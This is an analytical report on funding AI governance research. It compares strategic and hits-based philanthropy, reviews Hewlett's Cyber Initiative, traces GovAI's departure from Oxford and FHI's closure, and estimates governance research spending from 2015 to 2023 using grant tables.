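The evidence a strategic funder can demand depends on how far a field has developed. In an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Brest uses the KIPP charter schools as an example. Their first large donors relied on anecdotes and a plausible account of why the schools worked. A later study compared KIPP pupils with similar pupils elsewhere, and a randomised trial followed. Funders of AI governance can expect only some of these kinds of evidence, because researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to countries.

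Brest also acknowledges that in politics a plan can suddenly become useless. He quotes two writers on advocacy who advise funders to judge whether an organisation can adapt, rather than whether each of its campaigns went to plan. Here he comes close to Karnofsky, who trusts strong leaders.

### Ten risky grants and ten safe ones

Suppose two funders each make ten $1 million grants. Nine of the first funder's grants achieve nothing, and the tenth does $50 million worth of good. The second funder's grants each do $2 million worth of good, for a total of $20 million. Brest and Karnofsky would both prefer the first set of grants, despite its nine failures.

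A real funder can only estimate the odds of success and does not know that exactly one grant will succeed. The ranking depends on that estimate. The table assumes that each risky grant has the same independent chance of doing $50 million worth of good.

| Chance of success for each risky grant | Expected good from ten risky grants | Chance that all ten fail | Compared with the safe $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
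| 10% | $50 million | 35% | Better |
| 6% | $30 million | 54% | Better |
| 4% | $20 million | 66% | Equal |
| 2% | $10 million | 82% | Worse |
| 1% | $5 million | 90% | Worse |

The risky grants lose their advantage if their chance of success is below 4 per cent. The choice between the two portfolios can therefore depend on whether that chance is 3 or 10 per cent, which hardly anyone could tell from reading a proposal.

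The expected total depends only on the average probability of success, so uncertainty about that probability does not automatically count against the risky grants. A funder who thinks 10 per cent and 2 per cent are equally likely to be right should use 6 per cent, and should still take the risk. A funder who gives 10 per cent a one-in-three chance of being right and 1 per cent a two-in-three chance gets an average of 4 per cent, and has no reason to prefer either set of grants.

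However, these estimates are probably too optimistic on average for the grants a funder chooses. A funder who picks the ten most promising of 300 proposals will tend to pick ones it has overrated. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

The value of monitoring also depends on whether the funder has other good uses for the money. Suppose the first funder reviews its ten grants halfway through, after spending $500,000 on each. The review stops six of the nine failures, which saves $3 million, but it also has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the one success, an expected loss of $5 million. The review does more harm than good if the funder has nothing else to spend the money on. But if it has more applicants of the same quality, the $3 million can pay for three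 more grants with a combined expected value of $15 million, which far exceeds the expected loss.

### How much the models overlap

Expected value is as central to Brest's model as it is to Karnofsky's. Brest wants funders to weigh a grant's benefits against its costs and likelihood of success, even when they cannot quantify any of these. He describes an argument with James Wilsdon, a British professor of science policy, about foundations' support for failed efforts to secure an American cap on greenhouse gases and a global climate agreement. Wilsdon found it "pretty shocking" that the foundations had spent half a billion dollars on strategies with at best a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success. Brest replied that a large enough benefit justifies a large risk of failure, which is also the argument for hits-based giving.

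Hits-based funders increasingly have strategies. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the organisation's traditional approach as funding any project that is cost-effective enough, whoever had the idea. He now wants staff to take more responsibility for whole problems and to find founders for missing organisations, but he warns against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He also says Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for making AI go well.

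Brest has similar worries about control. He warns funders against hubris, wants them to involve grantees in planning, and prefers general support when the funder's and grantee's goals are reasonably well aligned. He and Karnofsky still disagree, mostly about evidence and authority. Brest asks for evidence behind each step in the plan and expects it to become more testable as the field matures. Karnofsky would let one well-informed person back an idea that most experts reject.

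Berger's example of an early AI bet is the training programme now called MATS, which students started as a side project. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with a grant of $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That looks like a hit, although a programme that accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants will often admit people who would have entered the field anyway. A strategic funder might also have renewed the grant, since the number of graduates who find relevant jobs is an easy indicator to track.

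### What a study of biologists found

The best quantitative evidence on patience and freedom in research funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with those of scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. The institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators experiment. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and defined deliverables, and were hard to renew after a failure.

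The institute chooses outstanding people, who would probably have done well with any funder. To allow for this, the economists compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had similar achievements, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. The institute's investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research. They also published more papers that did worse than their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

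This result supports giving able researchers time and freedom, but it is weaker support for hits-based giving as a whole. The institute backed scientists who had already impressed their peers, while Karnofsky wanted to back people whose ideas others disliked. The result is also weak evidence against Brest, because he too would give researchers wide discretion. Citations are a reasonable measure of success in biology, where other laboratories can check a result, but they are a less reliable measure in governance, where a paper can attract hundreds of citations and lead a government to adopt a bad policy.

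### The evaluation of Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

Hewlett's ten-year Cyber Initiative is the best documented attempt to apply strategic philanthropy in a neighbouring field. Brest uses it as an example of philanthropy addressing a "wicked" problem, one that nobody can define or solve once and for all. Because the problem was of this kind, Hewlett tried to build a field instead of promoting particular solutions.

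The Hewlett Foundation checked its progress several times. In 2016, halfway through the first five-year commitment, it hired the consultants Camber Collective to assess what was working. Hewlett's later *Evaluation of network building Cyber 2018* (2018) examined the attempt to connect experts with policymakers after barely two years of grants. It found that networks of experts already existed but were often unconnected, and that their knowledge often did not reach formal policymaking in governments and companies. Between the two reviews, Hewlett replaced its many small grants to think tanks with fewer, larger ones. Whether or not the first review prompted the change, it is the kind of course correction Brest has in mind.

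Informing Change began the final evaluation in summer 2022. It read internal documents and earlier studies, used survey data collected by Camber Collective, and interviewed foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. It concluded that Hewlett had greatly strengthened the field. Grantee universities had more students in their cyber programmes, and other universities had started their own. Journalists understood the subject better, but interviewees disagreed about whether policymakers did.

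However, Informing Change also found that technical and policy experts remained divided, which was one of the problems Hewlett had set out to solve. It could not tell whether the think tanks would find enough money to survive without Hewlett. Some interviewees suspected that the large early grants had put off other funders, who may have thought their money wasn't needed. If the interviewees are right, the size of the grants worked against Hewlett's theory of change, which included attracting other funders.

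The evaluation cannot establish how much of the field's growth Hewlett caused, because no comparable field faced the same hacks and public alarm without Hewlett's money. Many of the interviewees had also received that money and had good reason to be grateful for it. Conversations between researchers and officials are often private, so even an influential grantee might struggle to prove its influence.

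When the initiative closed, the Hewlett Foundation nevertheless called it "indispensable", while admitting that this was hard to prove. The foundation concluded that its grants had both created interest in cyber policy and benefited from it. In a shorter summary, it said only that it had "played a role", which fits the evidence better. Hewlett could use indicators to see whether the field was growing, but to show that the initiative was indispensable, it would have to know how much the field would have grown anyway.

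### Strategic philanthropy's own critics

As the founder of the consulting firm FSG, Mark Kramer did as much as almost anyone to promote strategic philanthropy, but he turned against it in 2024. He and Phillips argue in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that funders have become larger and more sophisticated without improving social conditions at a national level. They concede that well-researched strategies did produce better results, but not on the scale an equitable society needs. They want funders to pay for an open-ended process in which people find their own solutions, an approach they call empowerment philanthropy.

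Several practitioners disagreed. Ruth Levine (2024), in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*, complained that people use the term "strategic philanthropy" so loosely that it has become useless. She was also unimpressed by the argument that the model must have failed because large social problems remain. Another reply in Stanford Social Innovation Review found no compelling evidence that strategic philanthropy had failed. A response published by the Center for Effective Philanthropy pointed out that Kramer had helped write four different models over the years, often in tension with each other, and asked him for more humility.

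Levine's objection seems right. Poverty could have been worse without the grants, and few foundations are large enough to change national statistics. But the defenders of strategic philanthropy have no proof that it works. Brest admits that an experiment comparing it with other kinds of giving would be very hard to design. His case rests on the belief that people who pursue an outcome systematically are more likely to achieve it.

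An earlier and narrower criticism matters more for AI governance. Kramer, John Kania and Patty Russell argued that a plan for a wicked problem is out of date as soon as it is written. Katherine Fulton, who had worked on the same difficulties at the consultancy Monitor Institute, thought the argument overdue but warned that few people could put the alternative into practice. Brest accepts much of this. He quotes Patricia Patrizi and Elizabeth Thompson, who found that many foundations treat strategy as a document to finish before they start making grants, and he concludes that foundations should plan better rather than stop planning.

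AI policy can change faster than most plans allow. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that within a year he had gone from weakly favouring American chip subsidies to weakly opposing them. A foundation with a five-year plan to increase those subsidies could have met every target while its own adviser came to think they were harmful.

### When success itself might do harm

Experts may also disagree about whether a goal is good. Karnofsky advised funders to learn enough about a dispute to side with the experts who have the better arguments, while Brest leaves the choice of goal to the donor. Either way, the funder may choose wrongly. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the one big success does $50 million worth of harm instead. The expected value of the risky grants drops from $50 million to $20 million, the same as that of the safe ones. If the safe grants carry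 the same 30 per cent risk of doing harm instead of good, their expected value drops to $8 million and the risky ones are still worth more. The ranking therefore depends on which grants have the more doubtful goals. Those for unusual ideas probably do, since fewer people have had the chance to find flaws in these ideas.

Indicators are little help in detecting whether a grant is doing harm, because they measure progress towards its goal. A campaign for AI licences might get a bill introduced, passed and enforced on schedule, but the law could still cause a less careful country to take the lead in AI. A hits-based funder at least considers the worst case before making the grant, but it relies on a few people to judge how bad and how likely that case is.

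Funding projects without consensus also becomes more dangerous. Suppose five funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them funds it is about 41 per cent. Needing only one supporter is an advantage for a good idea that carries no risk of harm, but it also lets the most optimistic funder decide for everybody whether to back a campaign that could cause a bad law.

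Hits-based giving therefore seems better suited to research on what AI policy should be, where failure usually wastes money and one informed enthusiast may see something others have missed. Hewlett's approach to cyber policy leads to similar grants, since Hewlett also pays experts before anyone has settled on a solution. Advocacy for a particular policy needs more of Brest's method, with a written theory of change and regular reviews. It also needs indicators of harm, which Brest does not ask for. For example, a funder of advocacy for AI licensing could decide in advance what evidence of developers moving abroad would make it stop.

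### A record that could test a hits-based funder

A hits-based funder can explain almost any failure as an expected result of seeking large successes. The explanation may be true, but it makes bad judgement hard to detect. Coefficient Giving names some disappointments. Its work on gene drives, which could spread malaria-blocking traits through mosquitoes, has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came. Many science projects have stalled or made little difference to their fields. None of these examples concerns AI governance, and Coefficient Giving does not give the odds it had assigned to any of them.

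Such odds would be useful only across many grants, because a few famous successes or embarrassing failures cannot show whether they are right. A funder might believe that each of its risky grants has a 10 per cent chance of success, while a critic thinks the true figure is 2 per cent. If the first ten grants all fail, that result is only a little more than twice as likely under the critic's view. If the first thirty all fail, it is about thirteen times as likely, and the funder should start to doubt its estimate.

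A fair test would cover every large AI governance grant from a chosen period, including the forgotten ones. For each grant, the funder would publish how it had defined success, how likely it had thought success was, and what harm it had feared. People outside the organisation would then judge the results on a date fixed in advance. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's grant investigators wrote an internal case for each grant, and other staff turned it into the public explanation after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. The internal forecasts would therefore be better evidence than the public explanations.

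The main obstacle is that results can take many years. The Future of Humanity Institute started its governance programme twelve years after James Martin's gift, so a funder that made its final evaluation after five years would have found no effect on AI governance. In the meantime, funders can forecast smaller steps, such as whether a group will hire good researchers or whether an agency will use its report. Independent judges would also have to examine the grants that met their goals, because a successful campaign for a harmful law would otherwise count as a hit.

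## University programme or independent organisation: the funding of GovAI

Funders of a new field also have to decide who should employ the researchers. GovAI began as a university group and became a nonprofit in 2021, with many of the same people and the same main donor. The institute it left, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), stayed in the university and closed in April 2024. Comparing the two is useful for judging where to house a new field, though the comparison is imperfect.

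A university gives a new field credibility it has not yet earned, because an official who has never heard of AI governance still recognises the standing of an Oxford professor. Universities also have students who may become the field's next researchers, and colleagues in other departments who can spot mistakes. An academic with a permanent post can publish a finding that a donor dislikes without losing their salary.

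An independent organisation can hire faster than a university, match the salaries at think tanks or companies, and change what it studies without persuading a faculty. Hiring speed matters because grants have end dates. If a university takes nine months to fill a three-year post and the end date stays the same, the funder gets a quarter less work than it planned. But an independent organisation has to run its own payroll and raise its whole budget from donors.

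Although FHI had Oxford's name, it also had to raise its money from outside the university, and its researchers had to accept temporary contracts, according to Ough. Most of its staff did not have the job security that protects an academic's freedom.

### Funding through Oxford

GovAI grew out of Allan Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, which started in 2016. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which GovAI succeeded in 2018. At Oxford the team got most of its money through FHI, and the university handled most of FHI's money. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling $20.4 million.

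| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support, including part of the Governance of AI Program |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and research on humanity's long-term strategy |
| Between July 2018 and May 2020 | $939,263 | Posts for doctoral students |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two-year posts |
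| 2021 | $3,121,861 over two years | Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | $30,000 | Survey of economists |
| November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration |

The July 2018 grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, slightly more than the £13.3 million Oxford announced. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, roughly £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. The rest depended on successful hiring. Some of the money was for keeping and recruiting staff in Dafoe's programme, but Open Philanthropy did not list that amount separately, so GovAI's cost at Oxford cannot be calculated from these records.

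At the end of 2020, GovAI was still at Oxford and had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. It had produced two major reports and 15 academic publications that year. In its annual report, GovAI described Oxford as "a rich intellectual environment", mentioned growing links with the university's politics and computer science departments, and thanked the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council for funding.

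Some donors were already giving to GovAI without going through the university. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 to fund visits to GovAI by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university research groups. GovAI welcomed two visiting senior researchers that year, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, and both were on its core team after it left Oxford. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records a further $17,000 in 2021 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, given through the same nonprofit.

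FHI used this kind of arrangement too. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* shows that Open Philanthropy's last grant to the institute went through the charity Effective Ventures. An outside charity can pay for things that a university is slow to approve, but it cannot appoint anyone to a university post.

### Why GovAI left

There are two accounts of why GovAI left Oxford. Sandberg writes that it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021) instead says that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts and that the centre's status in the university depended on his Oxford appointment.

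GovAI said it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, mainly because administrative overheads would be much lower and it could take on new activities. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so leaving Oxford would change little for them.

GovAI's announcement is better evidence of what prompted the move, because it was written at the time. But GovAI had reason to be tactful, because several FHI researchers still needed the university's permission to join the new organisation. FHI's hiring freeze had also begun a few months earlier. Dafoe's new job probably determined when GovAI left, while the freeze made staying less attractive.

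Oxford's refusal had guarded against a conflict of interest, which GovAI then had to manage itself. GovAI planned for Dafoe to remain its co-leader while he worked at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement warned that this could bias the centre's research on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that staff would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest, and that it wanted a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority. By the relaunch in October 2021, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president, advising the organisation and working on research projects. This was a better arrangement, though it left a DeepMind employee in a prominent role.

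### Funding after Oxford

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. In its report for that year, it thanked Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous nonprofit donor. The list is longer than the one from 2020, but it includes no public research funder. The European Research Council had supported the team at Oxford, so GovAI now relied more heavily on private philanthropy.

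The table gives Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI itself, not to FHI. Open Philanthropy lists all of them except the last, which appears in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | General support, for visiting researchers |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 over two years | Field-building |
| Between December 2021 and May 2023 | $50,532 | Workshop on strategy for computing power |
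| Between December 2021 and May 2023 | $19,200 | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
| 2024, probably October | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 over three years | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 over two years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 in two grants | General support |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building |
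| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |

These grants total $15.8 million, and all but $450,000 of it came after GovAI left Oxford. About four-fifths of the money was general support. The true total is higher, because the June 2025 record also lists support in May 2025 without an amount.

Grants with different labels can have the same purpose. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* lists the same intended uses as the general support grant four months later: research and a "talent pipeline". The recorded amounts can also change. Open Philanthropy listed the May 2023 grant at $1.5 million in a version updated in March 2024, but Good Ventures lists it at $3 million after an update that July, so a total based on an old copy of the database would miss half of this grant.

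GovAI was independent of Oxford from 2021, but its grants still went through a fiscal sponsor, at first the Centre for Effective Altruism. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* records that Tallinn's $116,000 in 2023 went through the Effective Ventures Foundation. The sponsor had authority over GovAI, so GovAI still had a parent body, though a friendlier one than Oxford, which had been slow. GovAI now has its own American nonprofit with a British subsidiary, according to its privacy policy, and can receive grants directly.

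Most of GovAI's money came from Open Philanthropy. If the $3.8 million raised in 2021 includes the December grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on GovAI, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of that total, but its share of GovAI's whole income was somewhat smaller, because these figures leave out the anonymous donor and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

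### The freeze and closure of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew quickly after the 2018 grant and had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. GovAI was its largest team. In late 2020, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

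FHI's staff blame the bureaucracy. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation" and gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough reports that Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project, found a donor willing to pay for its expansion. The university could not easily accept the money, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

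The university has said much less. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university also told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, recalls a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

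In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release a racist email he had written in 1996, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not contributed to the closure.

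FHI was partly to blame for its bad relations with the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his delegation and his neglect of the university. Sandberg concedes in his report that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

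The donors' money probably made matters worse. According to Ough, FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A philosophy faculty that mostly fills long-term teaching posts would struggle to recruit biosecurity experts and programmers at that rate, even with goodwill. Sandberg attributes the large unspent part of the 2018 grant to the faculty's limited capacity to hire and the freezes that followed.

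Open Philanthropy could not fix this from outside the university. FHI asked it to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a $3.1 million grant through the university for more research scholars, although the faculty was allowing new appointments only occasionally and by negotiation.

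### How far the comparison supports independence

The timing is good evidence that GovAI was right to leave FHI, where it would probably have faced the same freeze. By June 2022 FHI's staff had fallen to its 2017 level, while GovAI had started advertising for research fellows and a chief of staff. GovAI also planned a conference, student prizes and more advice for policymakers. In the three and a half years from December 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended at least $15.3 million for GovAI, three-quarters of what it had recommended for the whole of FHI since 2016.

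Independence was not the only cause of that growth. Interest in AI policy and funding for it rose sharply over the same period, so a well-regarded university group might have grown too. GovAI was also not much larger when it relaunched. It named ten people on its core team, including Dafoe and an operations manager, compared with nine core researchers the year before.

The comparison also sets GovAI against only one troubled institute in one faculty. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built up a large staff inside a university, with a much larger sum from Open Philanthropy. Even in Oxford's philosophy faculty, the Global Priorities Institute, whose work was closer to ordinary academic research, was still open seven months after FHI closed. GovAI's subject was mostly political science, and it belonged to a philosophy faculty only because Bostrom's institute did. A politics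 department or policy school might have suited it better.

FHI's staff did not think independence was clearly better. They discussed leaving the university, joining one of its colleges and moving to the physics faculty. Ough reports that they were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020.

GovAI kept many of the benefits of being at a university after it became independent. It stayed in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel remained an FHI research fellow while he led it. Its economics lead, Anton Korinek, was a professor at the University of Virginia. GovAI expected other institutions to employ most of the people who worked with it, so universities were still paying for some of the expertise it used. Independence would be more expensive for a group without ties to universities.

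GovAI's history is better evidence for starting in a university and leaving later than for starting outside one. By 2021 Dafoe's team had published for several years, recruited from the university and won the confidence of a large donor. A few unknown researchers with no publications would have had much more trouble raising $3.8 million. But because it had stayed in the university, GovAI needed a new sponsor, website and management structure before it could expand.

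A donor who prefers a university can try to settle practical questions before giving. Open Philanthropy made part of its 2018 grant conditional on hiring, which protected its money if FHI failed to recruit. It would also have needed an agreement with the faculty on how long approving appointments would take, who would pay for the extra administrators, and whether the team could take its remaining funds elsewhere if the arrangement failed.

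## How much was spent on AI governance research, 2015 to 2023

There is no agreed total for AI governance research. Several people have added up spending on AI safety, but their counts mix governance with technical work and mostly leave out ethics and rights. The public grant records support only a rough range. From 2015 to 2023, private donors spent about $13 million to $53 million on governance research aimed at catastrophic risk. Adding research on security and the public interest raises the range to about $139 million to $194 million. These totals are new calculations that depend on many assumptions. For example, classifying CSET differently could multiply the lowest figure by more than six.

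### Existing estimates

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives an early count of spending by organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and were forecast to spend $10.5 million in 2017. These sums include technical research, strategy, outreach and training in rational thinking. They exclude near-term AI policy and research done for other reasons on subjects such as auditing.

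Total spending doubled in 2016, but budgets for AI strategy, the category closest to governance, grew by only about 20 per cent. The Centre for Effective Altruism thought this was probably because the route into non-technical work was harder to define and improve.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much work people did. Allan Dafoe's group at Yale was one of several small teams whose members mostly worked for little or no pay, so its work added little to the total. A researcher who moved from a poorly funded charity to OpenAI could raise measured spending on their work about tenfold without doing any more research.

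The choice of scope affects the estimate even more. The Centre for Effective Altruism mentioned in passing a new $27 million centre at the MIT Media Lab, whose plans were still unclear. This was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, and its commitments were over two and a half times the 2017 forecast for the whole AI safety field.

A later tally of AI safety grants by funder runs to 2024 and also leaves out ethics, fairness, privacy and effects on jobs. It lists about $46 million in grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million between February and August 2022, although some recipients may not have received or kept the money after FTX went bankrupt. The total for 2024 is about $111 million, which includes programmes run by the American government and AI companies. None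 of these figures separates governance from technical research.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give a cumulative total of $330 million by 2023 for Open Philanthropy alone. They report that funders and researchers shifted much of their attention to policy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they do not estimate how much of the funding also shifted.

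The closest thing to a separate count of governance funding is Muehlhauser's list of 37 Open Philanthropy grants from 2015 to 2020. He estimated that more than 90 per cent of the money supported AI governance in 22 of them, between 35 and 90 per cent in four, and less than 35 per cent in the other 11. He called these figures guesses and did not add up the money, but the list is still the best available guide to dividing the mixed grants.

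### From grant records to yearly spending

This section uses two definitions of AI governance research. The narrow one covers research mainly about catastrophic risk, and the broad one adds research on security and the public interest. CSET is hard to place because Open Philanthropy funded it out of concern about transformative AI, but most of its early research was about chips, skilled workers and China. If classified by subject, it fits only the broad definition.

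The definition also has to separate research from other ways of influencing AI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was $30 million, according to Campos and Schiff, and Muehlhauser put its governance share between 35 and 90 per cent, or $10.5 million to $27 million. That would be more than all other governance grants that year combined. Defenders of the grant argued that it might give Open Philanthropy more say in how OpenAI approached safety. Influence over a company is governance in Muehlhauser's sense, but it is not governance research, so the estimate leaves this grant out.

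Grant records do not always agree. Open Philanthropy lists its start-up grant to AI Safety Hub at $203,959, while a spreadsheet of its grants lists $235,000. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, reports that the website had 107 grants in the category for risks from advanced AI, but the downloadable file had only three.

The funder's categories do not separate out governance grants either. Open Philanthropy puts a project on export controls for AI chips in the same category as research on computational complexity theory. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines donation records from many sources, relies mostly on AI to label each donation's cause and carries a warning that the labels may be wrong. Somebody therefore has to read through the grants and decide what share of each mixed one went to governance. A share below 35 per cent of the Future of Humanity Institute's $12.25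 million grant of 2018 could be anything up to $4.3 million.

Multi-year grants then have to be divided among the years in which the recipients spent them. The $55 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET in January 2019 was for five years. Dividing it evenly adds $11 million to each year's total, whereas counting it all in 2019 would make that year look unusually large and add nothing to the next four.

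But the two later grants added $46.9 million in 2021, which was meant to fund CSET through 2025. With the $33 million left from the first grant, CSET had $79.9 million for the five years from 2021 to 2025, or about $16 million a year. The table shows both methods, in millions of dollars.

| Year | First grant, by award year | First grant, spread | All three grants, by award year | All three grants, spread |
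|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55 | 11 | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 11 | 46.9 | 16.0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Total | 55 | 55 | 101.9 | 70.0 |

For the first grant alone, the choice of method changes the annual figures but not the total. With all three grants, it also changes the total, because CSET still had about $32 million to spend in 2024 and 2025.

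Counting by award year can also hide a trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found that the amount awarded rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, but a straight line explained only about 42 per cent of the variation between years. If there were no trend, a slope at least that steep, up or down, would appear by chance about one time in nine. The organisation 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's records to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, which is less than CSET's award that year. It presumably spread the award over several years or did not count CSET as AI safety.

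Money that passes through an intermediary should be counted only once. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round reappears in the institute's grants to researchers, and Hewlett's $1 million for the ethics fund reappears in that fund's grants. The estimate therefore counts what the intermediary paid out and ignores what it received. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to do the same but thought there was enough regranting that it might have missed some.

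### The assumptions

The final step is to calculate a low and a high case. These rules apply to both:

- A grant awarded in the first half of a year starts in that year, and one awarded in the second half starts in the next.
- Spending is even over the grant's term, or over two years if the term is unknown.
- A pound is worth $1.30, and there is no adjustment for inflation.
- Twenty of Muehlhauser's 22 grants with a governance share above 90 per cent count at $257,000 each, the median for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, with half in the award year and half in the next. The other two, to CSET and GovAI, count at their recorded amounts.

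The first table covers the narrow definition.

| Money | Low case | High case | Years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy research in 2015 | None | $0.88 million | 2015 |
| Future of Life Institute's 2015 round | $1.83 million | $2.67 million | 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017, 32% in 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy to the Future of Humanity Institute: $2.00 million and $12.25 million | 10% | 35% | 2017–18 and 2019–21 |
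| Open Philanthropy to GovAI: $450,000, $2.54 million and $3 million | All | All | 2020, 2022–23 and 2023–24 |
| Eight of the 20 smaller Open Philanthropy grants | $257,000 each | $257,000 each | One awarded in 2016, two in 2017, one in 2018, four in 2020 |
| Open Philanthropy to Rethink Priorities: $2.73 million | All | All | 2022–23 |
| Open Philanthropy to MIT for research on AI trends: $13.28 million | None | All | 2022–24 |
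| Open Philanthropy to Epoch, which also studies AI trends: $1.96 million and $6.9 million | None | All | 2022–23 and 2023–24 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: $23 million for 2019–22 and $30 million for 2023 | None | 25% | 2019–23 |
| FTX Future Fund: $32 million | None | 25% | 2022 |

In 2014 the AI safety field's $1.75 million went in roughly equal parts to broad strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute and technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The high case assumes the strategy half stayed the same in 2015. The spending schedule for the Future of Life Institute's grants comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which allowed for universities taking months to pass money on.

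Nobody has published what share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's or the FTX Future Fund's money went to governance. The 25 per cent used here is based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, in which seven governance grants made up about 24 per cent of the money. FTX's advisers may have had quite different preferences. This report treats MIT's grant as lasting three years because Open Philanthropy lists the next grant in the series under 2025.

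The broad definition includes everything above and adds the following.

| Money | Low case | High case | Years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $70 million | $70 million | 2019–23, as in the CSET table |
| Hewlett to CSET: $2 million and $3 million | All | All | 2020–21 and 2022–24 |
| The other 12 smaller Open Philanthropy grants, on security and policy training | $257,000 each | $257,000 each | One awarded in 2017, two in 2018, nine in 2020 |
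| Open Philanthropy to the Center for a New American Security: $4.82 million | All | All | 2023–24 |
| Open Philanthropy to three other think tanks (Wilson Center, Carnegie Endowment and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung): $3.07 million | All | All | 2022–23 |
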